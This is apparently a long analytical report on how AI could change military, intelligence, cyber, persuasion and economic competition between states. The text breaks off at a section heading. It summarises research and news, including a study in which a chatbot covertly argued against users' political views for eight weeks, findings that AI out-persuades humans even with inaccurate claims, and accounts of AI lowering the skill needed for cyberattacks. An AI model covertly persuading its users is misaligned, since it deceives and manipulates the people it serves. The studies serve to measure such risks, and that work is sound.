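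Heitzenrater and colleagues go further and argue that AI might thicken the fog of war. They imagine "fog of war machines", software that would plan and run deception continuously, just as other software searches for targets. Such a system would direct swarms of physical and electronic decoys, move troops when no satellite was overhead, generate false radio traffic, and occasionally reveal a real unit to add to the confusion. AI could make deception routine, whereas in past wars it often depended on a few talented amateurs, such as those behind the phantom armies that misled Germany before D-Day.

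A simple calculation shows why decoys could work against AI targeting. Suppose an army hides 100 tanks among 900 decoys, and the enemy's AI flags 90 per cent of the tanks but also 10 per cent of the decoys. That gives 90 real targets and 90 false ones, so half the strikes are wasted. If the army deploys 4,900 decoys, fewer than one strike in six hits a tank. But if the enemy improves its software until it flags only 1 per cent of decoys, about two strikes in three hit tanks. The outcome depends on whether decoys get cheaper and more convincing faster than the software gets better at telling them from tanks.

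The RAND researchers also offer a mathematical reason to doubt that the finder will win. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is "NP-hard", which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because approximate methods often do well on practical cases. The researchers argue more persuasively that even a superintelligent system cannot analyse information it doesn't have.

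RAND researchers had already proposed the idea in War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* (2019). They doubted that an enemy could train software to spot the fakes, because a detector needs examples of genuine signals to learn from. An army could hide as much of its real traffic as possible and make the rest look fake. They wrote that this could make the data from sensors worth billions of dollars incomprehensible to people and machines alike.

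Simple methods may be enough to deceive an enemy's AI. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, found that many attacks designed to hide objects from image-recognition software by exploiting its weaknesses are impractical in the field, because the attacker would need to know too much about the enemy's system. They suggested that traditional concealment could serve instead. China's armed forces are preparing to use both approaches. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, describe troops learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed bad data to enemy computers.

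An army can also see its enemy's forces and still misread what the enemy intends. Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* illustrates this with the battle of Cannae in 216 BC, where the Romans had nearly all of Hannibal's forces in view. The Romans advanced against his weak centre, as he had expected, and his stronger troops closed in from the sides and destroyed them.

None of this proves that the hider will win. A decoy has to fool several kinds of sensor at once for days, and nobody has tested AI-run deception in a war between major powers. If deception does succeed on a large scale, it will weaken part of RAND's own case for greater numbers. When forces cannot find each other and fire into suspected areas, combat is closer to the linear law, under which quality counts for more. Cheap aircraft would then be most useful as decoys or scouts.

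### Central against local command

AI could centralize or decentralize command. A single system at headquarters might read every report and direct every unit, or swarms of machines might make their own decisions with no headquarters. Heitzenrater and colleagues think armed forces will instead keep some form of mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them.

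*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) treats the uneven spread of information between levels of command as a foundation of mission command rather than a flaw in it. A company commander can see that a bridge has collapsed, while headquarters knows that reinforcements are two days away. AI can help both of them think, but it cannot give either one facts the system has not received. The paper proposes using AI to condense reports on their way up and to reduce guidance to its essentials on the way down.

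This judgement depends on communications being slow or unreliable. If headquarters could receive everything its units saw, and had AI that could process it all, the case for local decisions would be weaker, and some commanders would be tempted to direct every squad themselves. RAND's conclusion looks fairly safe against an enemy who can jam radios and destroy relay stations. But it does not guarantee an American advantage. An earlier RAND study, covered in Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025), found signs that Chinese reformers want the PLA to adopt mission command too.

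### What an AI-assisted staff might gain

Before a commander decides, a staff gathers intelligence, works out what the enemy might do, drafts plans and checks them against supplies. The standard division of this work into sections goes back to Napoleon's time, and one section often has to wait for another. AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks on their own, could do much of this work at once. In a CSIS study, *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) describe an intelligence agent that sends its predictions of enemy moves straight to a targeting agent, which then checks possible strikes against the stock of munitions. They say agents can cut decision times from days to minutes.

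Supporters of military AI hope it will let a smaller force keep acting before a larger one has responded. Naval officers have long tried to strike effectively first, and *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* extends that principle to every kind of fighting. Scale AI, a company that sells such systems to the Pentagon, goes much further in *Agentic Warfare*, claiming that the first nation to make full use of AI agents in military decisions "will shape the course of the 21st century".

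Jensen and Strohmeyer compared three ways to organise an AI-assisted staff. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini more than 200 texts on military doctrine, the history of staffs and the work of three sociologists, and asked them to develop a design from each sociologist's ideas. The chatbots then scored the designs against three campaigns from Chinese doctrine: a blockade, a large missile and air strike, and a landing, with Taiwan as the likely target. Experienced officers discussed the results in three workshops of about ten people each.

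| Staff design | What the people do | Blockade | Strike | Landing | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Small sections check the work of an agent for each function | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | A commander chooses among plans from competing groups of agents | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | A small staff and its agents keep revising the plan together | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

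The study's summary says the Adaptive Staff won every scenario, but the Relational Staff scored higher in the landing scenario. The Adaptive Staff's overall score of 4.39 is also puzzling, since its three scenario scores average 4.23, though it leads overall with either figure.

A more serious problem is that the scores measure chatbots' opinions. The scores passed a standard test of statistical significance, but this shows only that the chatbots preferred some designs fairly consistently. No staff planned against a live opponent. Jensen and Strohmeyer claim that small AI-assisted staffs produced more options faster than traditional ones, but they did not score a traditional staff. They call the results illustrative and ask for years of proper experiments. They also disclose that Strohmeyer works for Scale AI, whose software the team used, and that the Pentagon's AI office supported the study.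 The study offers designs worth testing, but it cannot show that any of them would help win a battle.

### When speed stops paying

Some evidence from exercises with people is less encouraging. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 wargame at the US Army War College in which one team used the same Scale AI software with OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The system quickly produced a plausible plan that ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw half an hour into the game, but one of them still deferred to the system, saying "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

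In another exercise that month, officers had to recommend a response to a Chinese cyberattack. They forgot to consider Taiwan, and the AI didn't mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent. Two exercises, which they call anecdotal, are far too little evidence for that, especially since much stronger models have replaced the one used. The player's deference is a more lasting problem, because a better model would make fewer mistakes but people might also check it less.

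Faster planning also shortens an operation only by the time that planning would have taken. If a staff needs two days to plan and ships need ten days to move troops and ammunition, an instant plan shortens the operation from twelve days to ten. Shortening it further would require more ships or closer bases. Haste can even help the enemy, because a staff that acts within minutes on false data has less time to discover the deception. Jensen and Strohmeyer recognise a version of this problem in the Adaptive Staff, whose agents may act on data that the PLA has planted or lose time waiting for updates that jamming has blocked.

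In a crisis, speed may work against a government's aims. Jensen and Strohmeyer recall the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders during the Cuban Missile Crisis and concede that human discretion could be essential in the first days of a blockade. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre fears a more extreme outcome. If both sides keep automating, they could lose control, which he calls a "singularity" in warfare.

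### The case that enemies adapt

Many researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) accepts that AGI would bring real military advantages but thinks that people tend to overestimate them. He makes this argument in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

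Weisiger argues that even a perfect mind would be limited in war because opponents learn to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, no amount of intelligence can win more than a third of rounds, on average, against a player who chooses at random. Weisiger's historical example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The German plan was brilliant, but if the French and British had recognised it sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have been a gamble. Weisiger also expects a newly deployed system to have blind spots that a motivated enemy would find.

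Speed has similar limits. When drones became important in Ukraine, both sides responded with jammers and simple nets. Any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target, and modern firepower is so heavy that nothing survives for long near the front. An army with AGI would therefore have to keep replacing its machines, and the rate of factory production would limit how fast it could fight. Weisiger adds that simpler AI would already provide many of the benefits of speed, so the further gain from AGI would be smaller than it seems.

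Even a complete battlefield victory might not achieve its political purpose. The United States failed to establish its preferred governments in Afghanistan and Iraq despite having ample firepower. Weisiger also expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting the vital interests of states that have them. If leaders accepted these arguments, they would have little reason to attack a rival merely because it was close to AGI.

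### The case for wonder weapons

Weisiger calls the opposing idea "wonder-weapons" and gives as examples a cyberattack that disarms an enemy completely, sensors that make the whole battlefield visible, and machines that outthink and outfight human soldiers. Defenders of this idea can accept that enemies adapt but reply that adaptation takes time and the war may end first. Ukraine and Russia have had years to copy each other, but the coalition defeated Iraq in six weeks in 1991, long before Iraq could have developed an answer to stealth aircraft and guided bombs.

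If AI speeds up the design of weapons and tactics, the side with better AI may answer each countermeasure before its opponent has finished deploying it. Unlike a single invention such as the tank, an advanced AI might improve sensors, drones, planning and cyberattacks in the same month. A rival that found a defence against one of these would still face the others. This is a serious weakness in the argument that no single capability decides a major war.

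Weisiger's critics have some historical support too. OpenAI's *International Security* cites the historian Daniel Headrick's account of how steamships and quinine, a drug against malaria, extended European military power in the nineteenth century. But most of the peoples that Europeans conquered had no industry that could copy a steamship. China can build nearly anything that the United States can, so a war between them would probably resemble those conquests less than the critics' argument requires. Iraq is a weak precedent for the same reason. Unless AI shortens the leader's cycle of invention and production much more than the follower's, Weisiger's argument is the stronger one for wars between major powers.

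Armed forces could test that condition by running exercises between two teams with equal budgets, giving one of them newer AI, and letting the losing team change its tactics and equipment between rounds. If Weisiger is right, the advantage should shrink over several rounds, but if the wonder-weapon view is right, it should persist or grow because the leading team would adapt faster. Armed forces could also test the best available sensors against the best decoys and count how many strikes hit real targets as both improved.

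Analysts could measure how long each new AI-enabled weapon keeps most of its effect in actual wars and compare this with the length of the campaign. An advantage that lasts three months would matter little in a three-year war but might decide a six-week one. Analysts would also need to see whether the side with better AI was running out of ideas or machines, since a shortage of machines would support Weisiger's point about factories. The most informative cases would involve opponents of similar industrial strength, since under both views a modern force will quickly defeat a badly prepared one.

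## What could AI add to intelligence, cyber operations and influence?

States also compete without fighting, by spying on each other, breaking into each other's computer networks and trying to sway each other's publics. AI could help with all three without waiting for factories to build new weapons. But many of these advantages depend on secrecy and may disappear once a rival discovers them, so whether AI could bring lasting dominance this way depends on whether each advantage accumulates or expires.

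### From collection to decision

An intelligence agency collects material such as intercepted calls, satellite images and reports from human sources. Its staff translate it, search for the small part that matters, combine that with other evidence, judge what is likely to happen and brief someone who can act. Agencies usually collect far more than their staff can review, so AI could help most with the steps between collection and briefing.

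Suppose an agency intercepts a million foreign-language messages a day, of which 100 matter. Software that translates them all, catches 90 of the important ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would leave analysts with about 10,000 messages to read, fewer than one in a hundred of them useful. A better model that caught the same 90 but wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the rest would leave about 190, nearly half of them useful. In both cases analysts would never read the ten important messages the software missed, and an adversary who learned what kinds of messages it misses could write more of them.

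Using AI to combine intelligence sources takes a lot of preparation. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, RAND, 2025) studied how the US Air Force could fuse several kinds of intelligence to find and track targets. It concluded that people must first build and label the datasets carefully, and that analysts should learn where a system is likely to fail. It also warned that analysts who rely on AI may lose the skills needed to notice its mistakes.

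Pruet, Makanju and colleagues write in *AI and International Security* (2026) that AI has become about as accurate as experts at predicting world events. They cite studies from 2024 and 2025, so current models may well do better. But researchers usually test forecasters on questions with clear answers and fixed deadlines. A government planning a surprise attack will also try to mislead anyone forecasting it.

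All four authors worked at OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in governments adopting advanced AI and consulting AI companies about it. They interviewed former officials such as H. R. McMaster, once the US national security adviser, but also OpenAI's own chief economist. Still, the paper's main theme is uncertainty, and none of the interviewees expressed confidence in predicting how AI would change security.

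Pruet and colleagues also describe how a small lead in planning could have a large effect. Some moves look attractive but turn out to be traps several steps later. If one side's AI can reliably look six steps ahead and the other's only five, the first side can set traps that the second cannot see. The advantage would then grow in jumps, whenever more computing power let a planner look far enough ahead to see a common kind of trap. The argument is theoretical and fits chess better than war, where chance and missing information make distant steps hard for anyone to calculate.

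Decision-makers must still be able to use what they learn. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, told Pruet and colleagues that an organisation unable to absorb AI is like a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Good intelligence may not be enough even when leaders believe it. The United States foresaw Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine but could not prevent it.

### Could AI shorten the life of secrets?

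Pruet and colleagues divide secrets into two kinds. One kind, social secrets, is information about people, such as what a cabinet said about its war plans. AI might infer some of these secrets from patterns of behaviour, without a spy or a leak. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, told them that the United States is also at risk, because its operations follow patterns that enemies could detect.

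Technological secrets are facts about the physical world or mathematics, so anyone clever enough can rediscover them. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but outside researchers independently discovered and published the idea years later. An AI that is good at science might rediscover a weapon designer's secret in the same way, without stealing blueprints.

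These two advantages would last for different lengths of time. A state that infers a rival's plans from the rival's habits can lose that insight when those habits change. In the Second World War, the Allies sometimes sent an aircraft to "discover" a convoy they already knew about from decoded messages, so that the Germans would not suspect their codes had been broken. An agency that relied on AI would also risk exposing its secret source each time it used it. A rival cannot take back a technological secret once another state has rediscovered it, but rediscovery often helps the follower more than the leader because it ends the leader's monopoly.

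States can store encrypted messages that they cannot yet read and wait for a breakthrough, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Governments had long warning of the threat from quantum computers. The algorithm that threatens common encryption dates from 1994, and the American standards agency NIST announced a competition for replacements in 2015. If an AI system found a new mathematical attack, governments might get no such warning. The state with the largest archive would then gain most, though some of its messages would be too old to matter.

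AI could also make some secrets easier to keep. Pruet and colleagues point out that a state might make an important scientific advance inside a small data centre, where satellite images would show almost nothing. A country could therefore understand its rival's current plans better but know less about the rival's future weapons.

### The patching window

Cyber operations depend on flaws in software. AI that finds these flaws faster helps both attackers, who can write code to exploit them, and defenders, who can write patches. But a patch protects a system only after its owner installs it. A company may update its laptops overnight but wait months to update the software that runs a power station.

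The patching window is the time between the discovery of a flaw and its repair on important systems. A state that gets a better flaw-finding tool first can use the window to repair its own systems or to break into its rival's. Doing both is hard because the two countries use much of the same commercial software. If the state tells the manufacturer about a flaw, the patch will protect the rival too. If it stays silent, its own companies remain exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

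Suppose one state gets an AI tool for finding software flaws six months before its rival. If it takes four months to patch its essential systems, it will finish two months before the rival can look for the same flaws. If patching takes nine months, the rival will have three months in which to attack. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* therefore urges users of business software to strengthen their defences "in the next few months".

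Advantages in this field can spread very quickly. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking puzzles that most beginners could not solve and technical users found hard, even with eight hours and the chatbots of August 2025. People with no cyber expertise can now solve the same puzzles in under an hour with Claude Code, a commercial programming agent. Puzzles are easier than well-defended networks, but the researchers think beginners can already attack many unpatched systems, or will soon be able to.

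### The National Security Agency and Mythos

Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, made this a practical problem for governments rather than a forecast. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic had limited access to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous for a wider release. Two sources told Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, was among the users, although the Pentagon was trying to cut Anthropic off in a dispute over military uses. It was unclear how the NSA used the model, but other organisations mainly used it to search their own systems for flaws. Reuters repeated Axios' report but could not immediately verify it (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

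*Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) summarises a June Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for entering networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up the system. According to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement.

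Defenders were also using Mythos to find flaws. WinBuzzer reports that Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, and that the company was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. An American official said that the model had found weaknesses in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*). Even the NSA's access was not secure. In late June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency could no longer use the newest version.

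ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) reports that by August the NSA was using Mythos for defence and testing it for attack. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be much harder without the model. Current and former officials described tests of whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks. One recently departed official said giving up the model would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

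These accounts rest largely on anonymous sources and provide more evidence of access and testing than of results. They show that the same model can serve both sides of the contest. They also suggest that the window might be short, since American experts quoted in August thought China was six months or less behind in the most advanced models.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Several research groups expect attackers to gain first. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that AI will probably favour attackers in the near term because it speeds up important stages of an attack and lowers the skill required. In a RAND study, Burdette and colleagues think defenders could gain more in the long run. According to ScienceBlog's account of their reasoning, an attacker today needs to find only one flaw among millions of lines of code, while the defender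 must protect everything. That advantage would shrink if AI helped programmers write software with far fewer flaws.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe gave a more general reason for this pattern in 2019. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), they found that extra investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high. To see how this could happen, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance, p, of finding any one of them. If they search independently and the defender patches at once, the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which number 100 × p × (1 − p) on average.

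| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Usable flaws left to the attacker, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | about 1 | about 63% |
| 99.9% | about 0.1 | about 10% |

Better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and then help the defender. But an attacker who needs only one way in remains dangerous until the defender finds almost every flaw. Defenders would do better if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws, and worse if patching were slow.

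Cost could also delay the defender's advantage. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, warns that the best AI may become too expensive to run across a defender's whole network, while an attacker can afford to aim it at one part. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks defenders can gain more than attackers if they keep up as flaws are discovered faster, but calls this "far from guaranteed". Defensive AI is also a target, and ScienceBlog notes that an attacker who took over the AI monitoring a network could gain control of the whole network.

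Even a clear advantage for attackers would not make cyber weapons decisive. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that states have used them almost entirely for limited, tactical purposes because attackers could not predict the effects with confidence, had to work around complicated secrecy rules, and lacked enough experts to run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. If the effects remain hard to predict, a leader who relied on cyberattacks to win a war would be taking a great risk.

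An intruder who enters a network through a security flaw can leave hidden software behind and keep its access after the target repairs the flaw. ChinaTechNews reports that Chinese hackers penetrated American communications networks, water systems and power grids in the campaigns known as Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. A state could accumulate thousands of such footholds over several years and use them together in a crisis. It could also lose many of them at once if its rival acquired AI that was good at finding them. An attacker with a lasting lead in AI could keep replacing the footholds it lost, but one with a six-month lead would have to use its access or lose it.

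### Persuasion in a single conversation

AI is already very good at changing people's minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

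| Human persuaders | Their average effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching against the AI did not significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence.

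The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote about 294 words per message with almost no delay, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart, which would be useful to a propagandist.

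But in a follow-up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

The participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation, which lasted about 14 minutes on average. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. Its 3,160 participants, mostly registered voters from three American states, first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study, with features similar to ChatGPT's. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other groups used a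 normal chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| Treatment | Change in opinion, in standard deviations | Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. The broader measure of opinion, which combined three questions, did show a small effect.

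Hidden persuasion had few opportunities to work. After five weeks, only a third of users in that group had seen any mention of the policy. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40 per cent of users never saw the message. Lack of exposure explains only part of the result, because even among people who saw the message, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Users with more openings received the message more than twice as often as those with few, but their opinions moved no further.

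Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A determined company could try harder to influence users than Velez and colleagues did, for example by training the model to persuade, but the company would be easier to catch.

### From a conversation to a foreign public

Governments that want to influence a rival's population also have to reach it. American chatbots are largely unavailable in China, and Americans have many chatbots to choose from. China may have a better chance of reaching people abroad, because its companies publish AI models that foreigners can download and build into their own products. But a bias in such a model would have to appear in its answers to influence anyone, and outsiders could look for it there. Velez and colleagues recommend regular audits that ask chatbots the same questions over time.

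The effect of an influence campaign also depends on how many people it reaches. If one adult in a hundred had a conversation as persuasive as those in Hackenburg's experiments, average national opinion would move by about 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. Several months later, only about 0.02 points would remain. The other side could also use AI to argue back, and a shift in public opinion might not change what the government did.

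Velez and colleagues concede that even the small effect they found could matter in a close election. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that AI was more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, so a campaign that could get people to talk to an AI might gain something. Hackenburg and colleagues think repeated conversations might sustain the effect or add to it, but weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no clear sign that it was growing. On present evidence, a state using AI to influence a foreign public would have to keep renewing that influence, and could lose it if the operation were discovered.

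Persuasion may be more useful to a spy than to a propagandist. A foreign service that wants an engineer to open a file, or an official to share a document, needs that person to reply and keep talking. This is much closer to what Hackenburg and colleagues tested than reaching a large audience or changing opinions lastingly. But their participants had nothing to lose by agreeing, while an official who agreed could go to prison.

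## Could an AI lead become lasting economic dominance?

States have to keep renewing an edge in intelligence or persuasion, but an economic lead can build on itself because a richer country has more to invest in further growth. An early lead in AI might therefore grow until rivals could not catch up. This depends mainly on how growth changes with the size of an economy and how quickly rivals could copy the leader.

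### Why growth rates matter

Two economies that grow at the same rate keep their relative sizes. If one starts with an output of 1 and the other with 0.8, and both grow by 3 per cent a year, each is about 2.4 times as large after 30 years. The leader still produces 1.25 times as much as the follower.

The gap widens if larger economies grow faster. Suppose each country's output, Y, follows dY/dt = 0.03Y², and the follower learns nothing from the leader. The growth rate is then 0.03Y, so the leader starts at 3 per cent a year and the follower at 2.4 per cent. Solving the equation gives Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − 0.03Y₀t), where Y₀ is initial output and t is time in years.

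| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.36 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.63 |
| 30 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 33 | 100 | 3.8 | 26 |

Most of the divergence comes late. The follower's government might see nothing alarming in the first 20 years, but by year 30 the leader is growing by 30 per cent a year and the follower by less than 9 per cent.

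The equation cannot hold forever, since it gives the leader infinite output after 33 years and four months. A real economy would run short of energy, minerals or land first. The example also leaves out copying, trade and anything governments might do. Trade alone could reverse the result. If the follower formed a single trading bloc with a third country that had an output of 0.3, the bloc would start at 1.1 and reach 110 after 30 years, while the leader would reach 10.

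### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson uses the same kind of equation in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a Forethought essay that he calls speculative. He first argues that a country today can turn output into more machines but cannot quickly produce more workers. If AI and robots could do all the work that people do, the country could use its output to add labour as well as machines, and each round of growth would make the next one faster. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

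Davidson then considers what could stop a leader. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so if all the other countries traded with each other, they would outgrow it. To avoid this, a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output. He thinks leading in AI could raise the United States above half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. That figure works if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, rather than to the American share itself. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

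But no country can make everything it needs. Making advanced chips depends on specialised firms in many countries, such as the Dutch company ASML. In Davidson's example, a sudden break in trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. He thinks a leader might accept this, or separate from its trading partners gradually, if it were growing fast enough to recover the loss quickly.

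The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that followers could copy the leader. They can take apart a robot, train their own models on the outputs of the leader's, or learn from what the leader's companies publish. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell their services abroad, and many of the new robots would be built abroad, in Germany for example. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies wanted to make. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends its export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

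His second argument is about unclaimed resources. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured much of the rest would have an enormous economic base. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of these resources, which would not widen its lead. But even a proportional share could make a temporary lead permanent, because followers could later copy the leader's technology but not the energy it had claimed. The argument therefore explains how a lead might last, but not how a country would gain one, unless the first to arrive can take nearly everything.

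### Would ideas spread fast enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks a leader could stay ahead with less effort. In a public exchange with Davidson, he argued that copying happens at human speed. If AI made the leader's research 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also become harder, because AI systems in a data centre would hold the secrets that thousands of employees hold today.

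Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, and that copying is easier than inventing because the copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo answered that AI six months behind the leader's would be far too weak during an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress in which AI does the research that improves AI. Davidson accepted much of this for a very fast explosion, in which he thought a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But he expected the explosion to eventually reach the limits of possible improvement, after which followers could catch up in software while the leader was still building factories.

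Much therefore depends on how fast robots and factories could multiply while the lead lasted. Davidson estimates that just after AGI, physical capital would double in about a year, so a six-month lead would add only about 40 per cent to the leader's stock. If capital doubled every month, the same lead would multiply the stock by 64. Davidson has since said that the leader's AI would be well beyond AGI by the relevant time, which makes fast doubling more plausible than he first thought. But neither Davidson nor Kokotajlo has evidence that robots could multiply that quickly, and Kokotajlo's argument depends on it unless the leader could sabotage its rivals or keep them out of advanced AI for years.

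### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

Davidson and Kokotajlo argue mostly from examples. Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), written for RAND, uses a mathematical model to find out when a lead closes and when it grows. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer catch up within the relevant period without a large outside shock. RAND's short summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, explains that two countries with equally good models can still have very different economic results. A follower may therefore need to do more than match the leader's models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to do in January 2025 despite export controls.

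The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- T, technology: how much each unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI does the work.
- D, deployment: how much labour AI adds across the economy.
- H, hardware: the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI.
- K, capital: other buildings and equipment per person.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs. A gap of 0 means they are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The income gap is G = 0.3K + 0.7(T + D). When hardware is too scarce to run all the AI that firms want to use, H replaces D.

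Three equations describe how the gaps change, here with simpler letters than Sytsma uses:

- dT/dt = a₁T + β × (the smaller of D and H)
- dD/dt = a₂D + ρT − τ × (the amount by which D exceeds H, if any)
- dH/dt = a₃H + μG

The numbers a₁, a₂ and a₃ give each gap's effect on itself. A negative value means the gap tends to close as the follower copies the leader. At −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. A positive a₁ means better AI helps the leader pull further ahead in AI, as in an intelligence explosion.

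The other parameters link the gaps. Firms learn from using AI and improve it (β), and they find more uses for better AI (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ), while a shortage of hardware limits deployment (τ). The leader also gets a head start, which adds a constant to each equation for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades.

Capital can respond in two ways. If it adjusts quickly and costs the same in both blocs, investment soon follows productivity, and the income gap becomes T + D. If it adjusts slowly, the capital gap moves 7 to 12 per cent of the way towards the income gap each year. Combining these two responses with the supply of hardware gives four cases.

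| | Enough hardware | Too little hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | The gap grows if βρ > a₁a₂ or a₁ + a₂ > 0 | The gap grows if βμ > a₁(a₃ + μ) or a₁ + a₃ + μ > 0 |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same condition applies, but incomes diverge more slowly | The result depends on technology, hardware and capital together, with no simple formula |

### When a gap closes and when it grows

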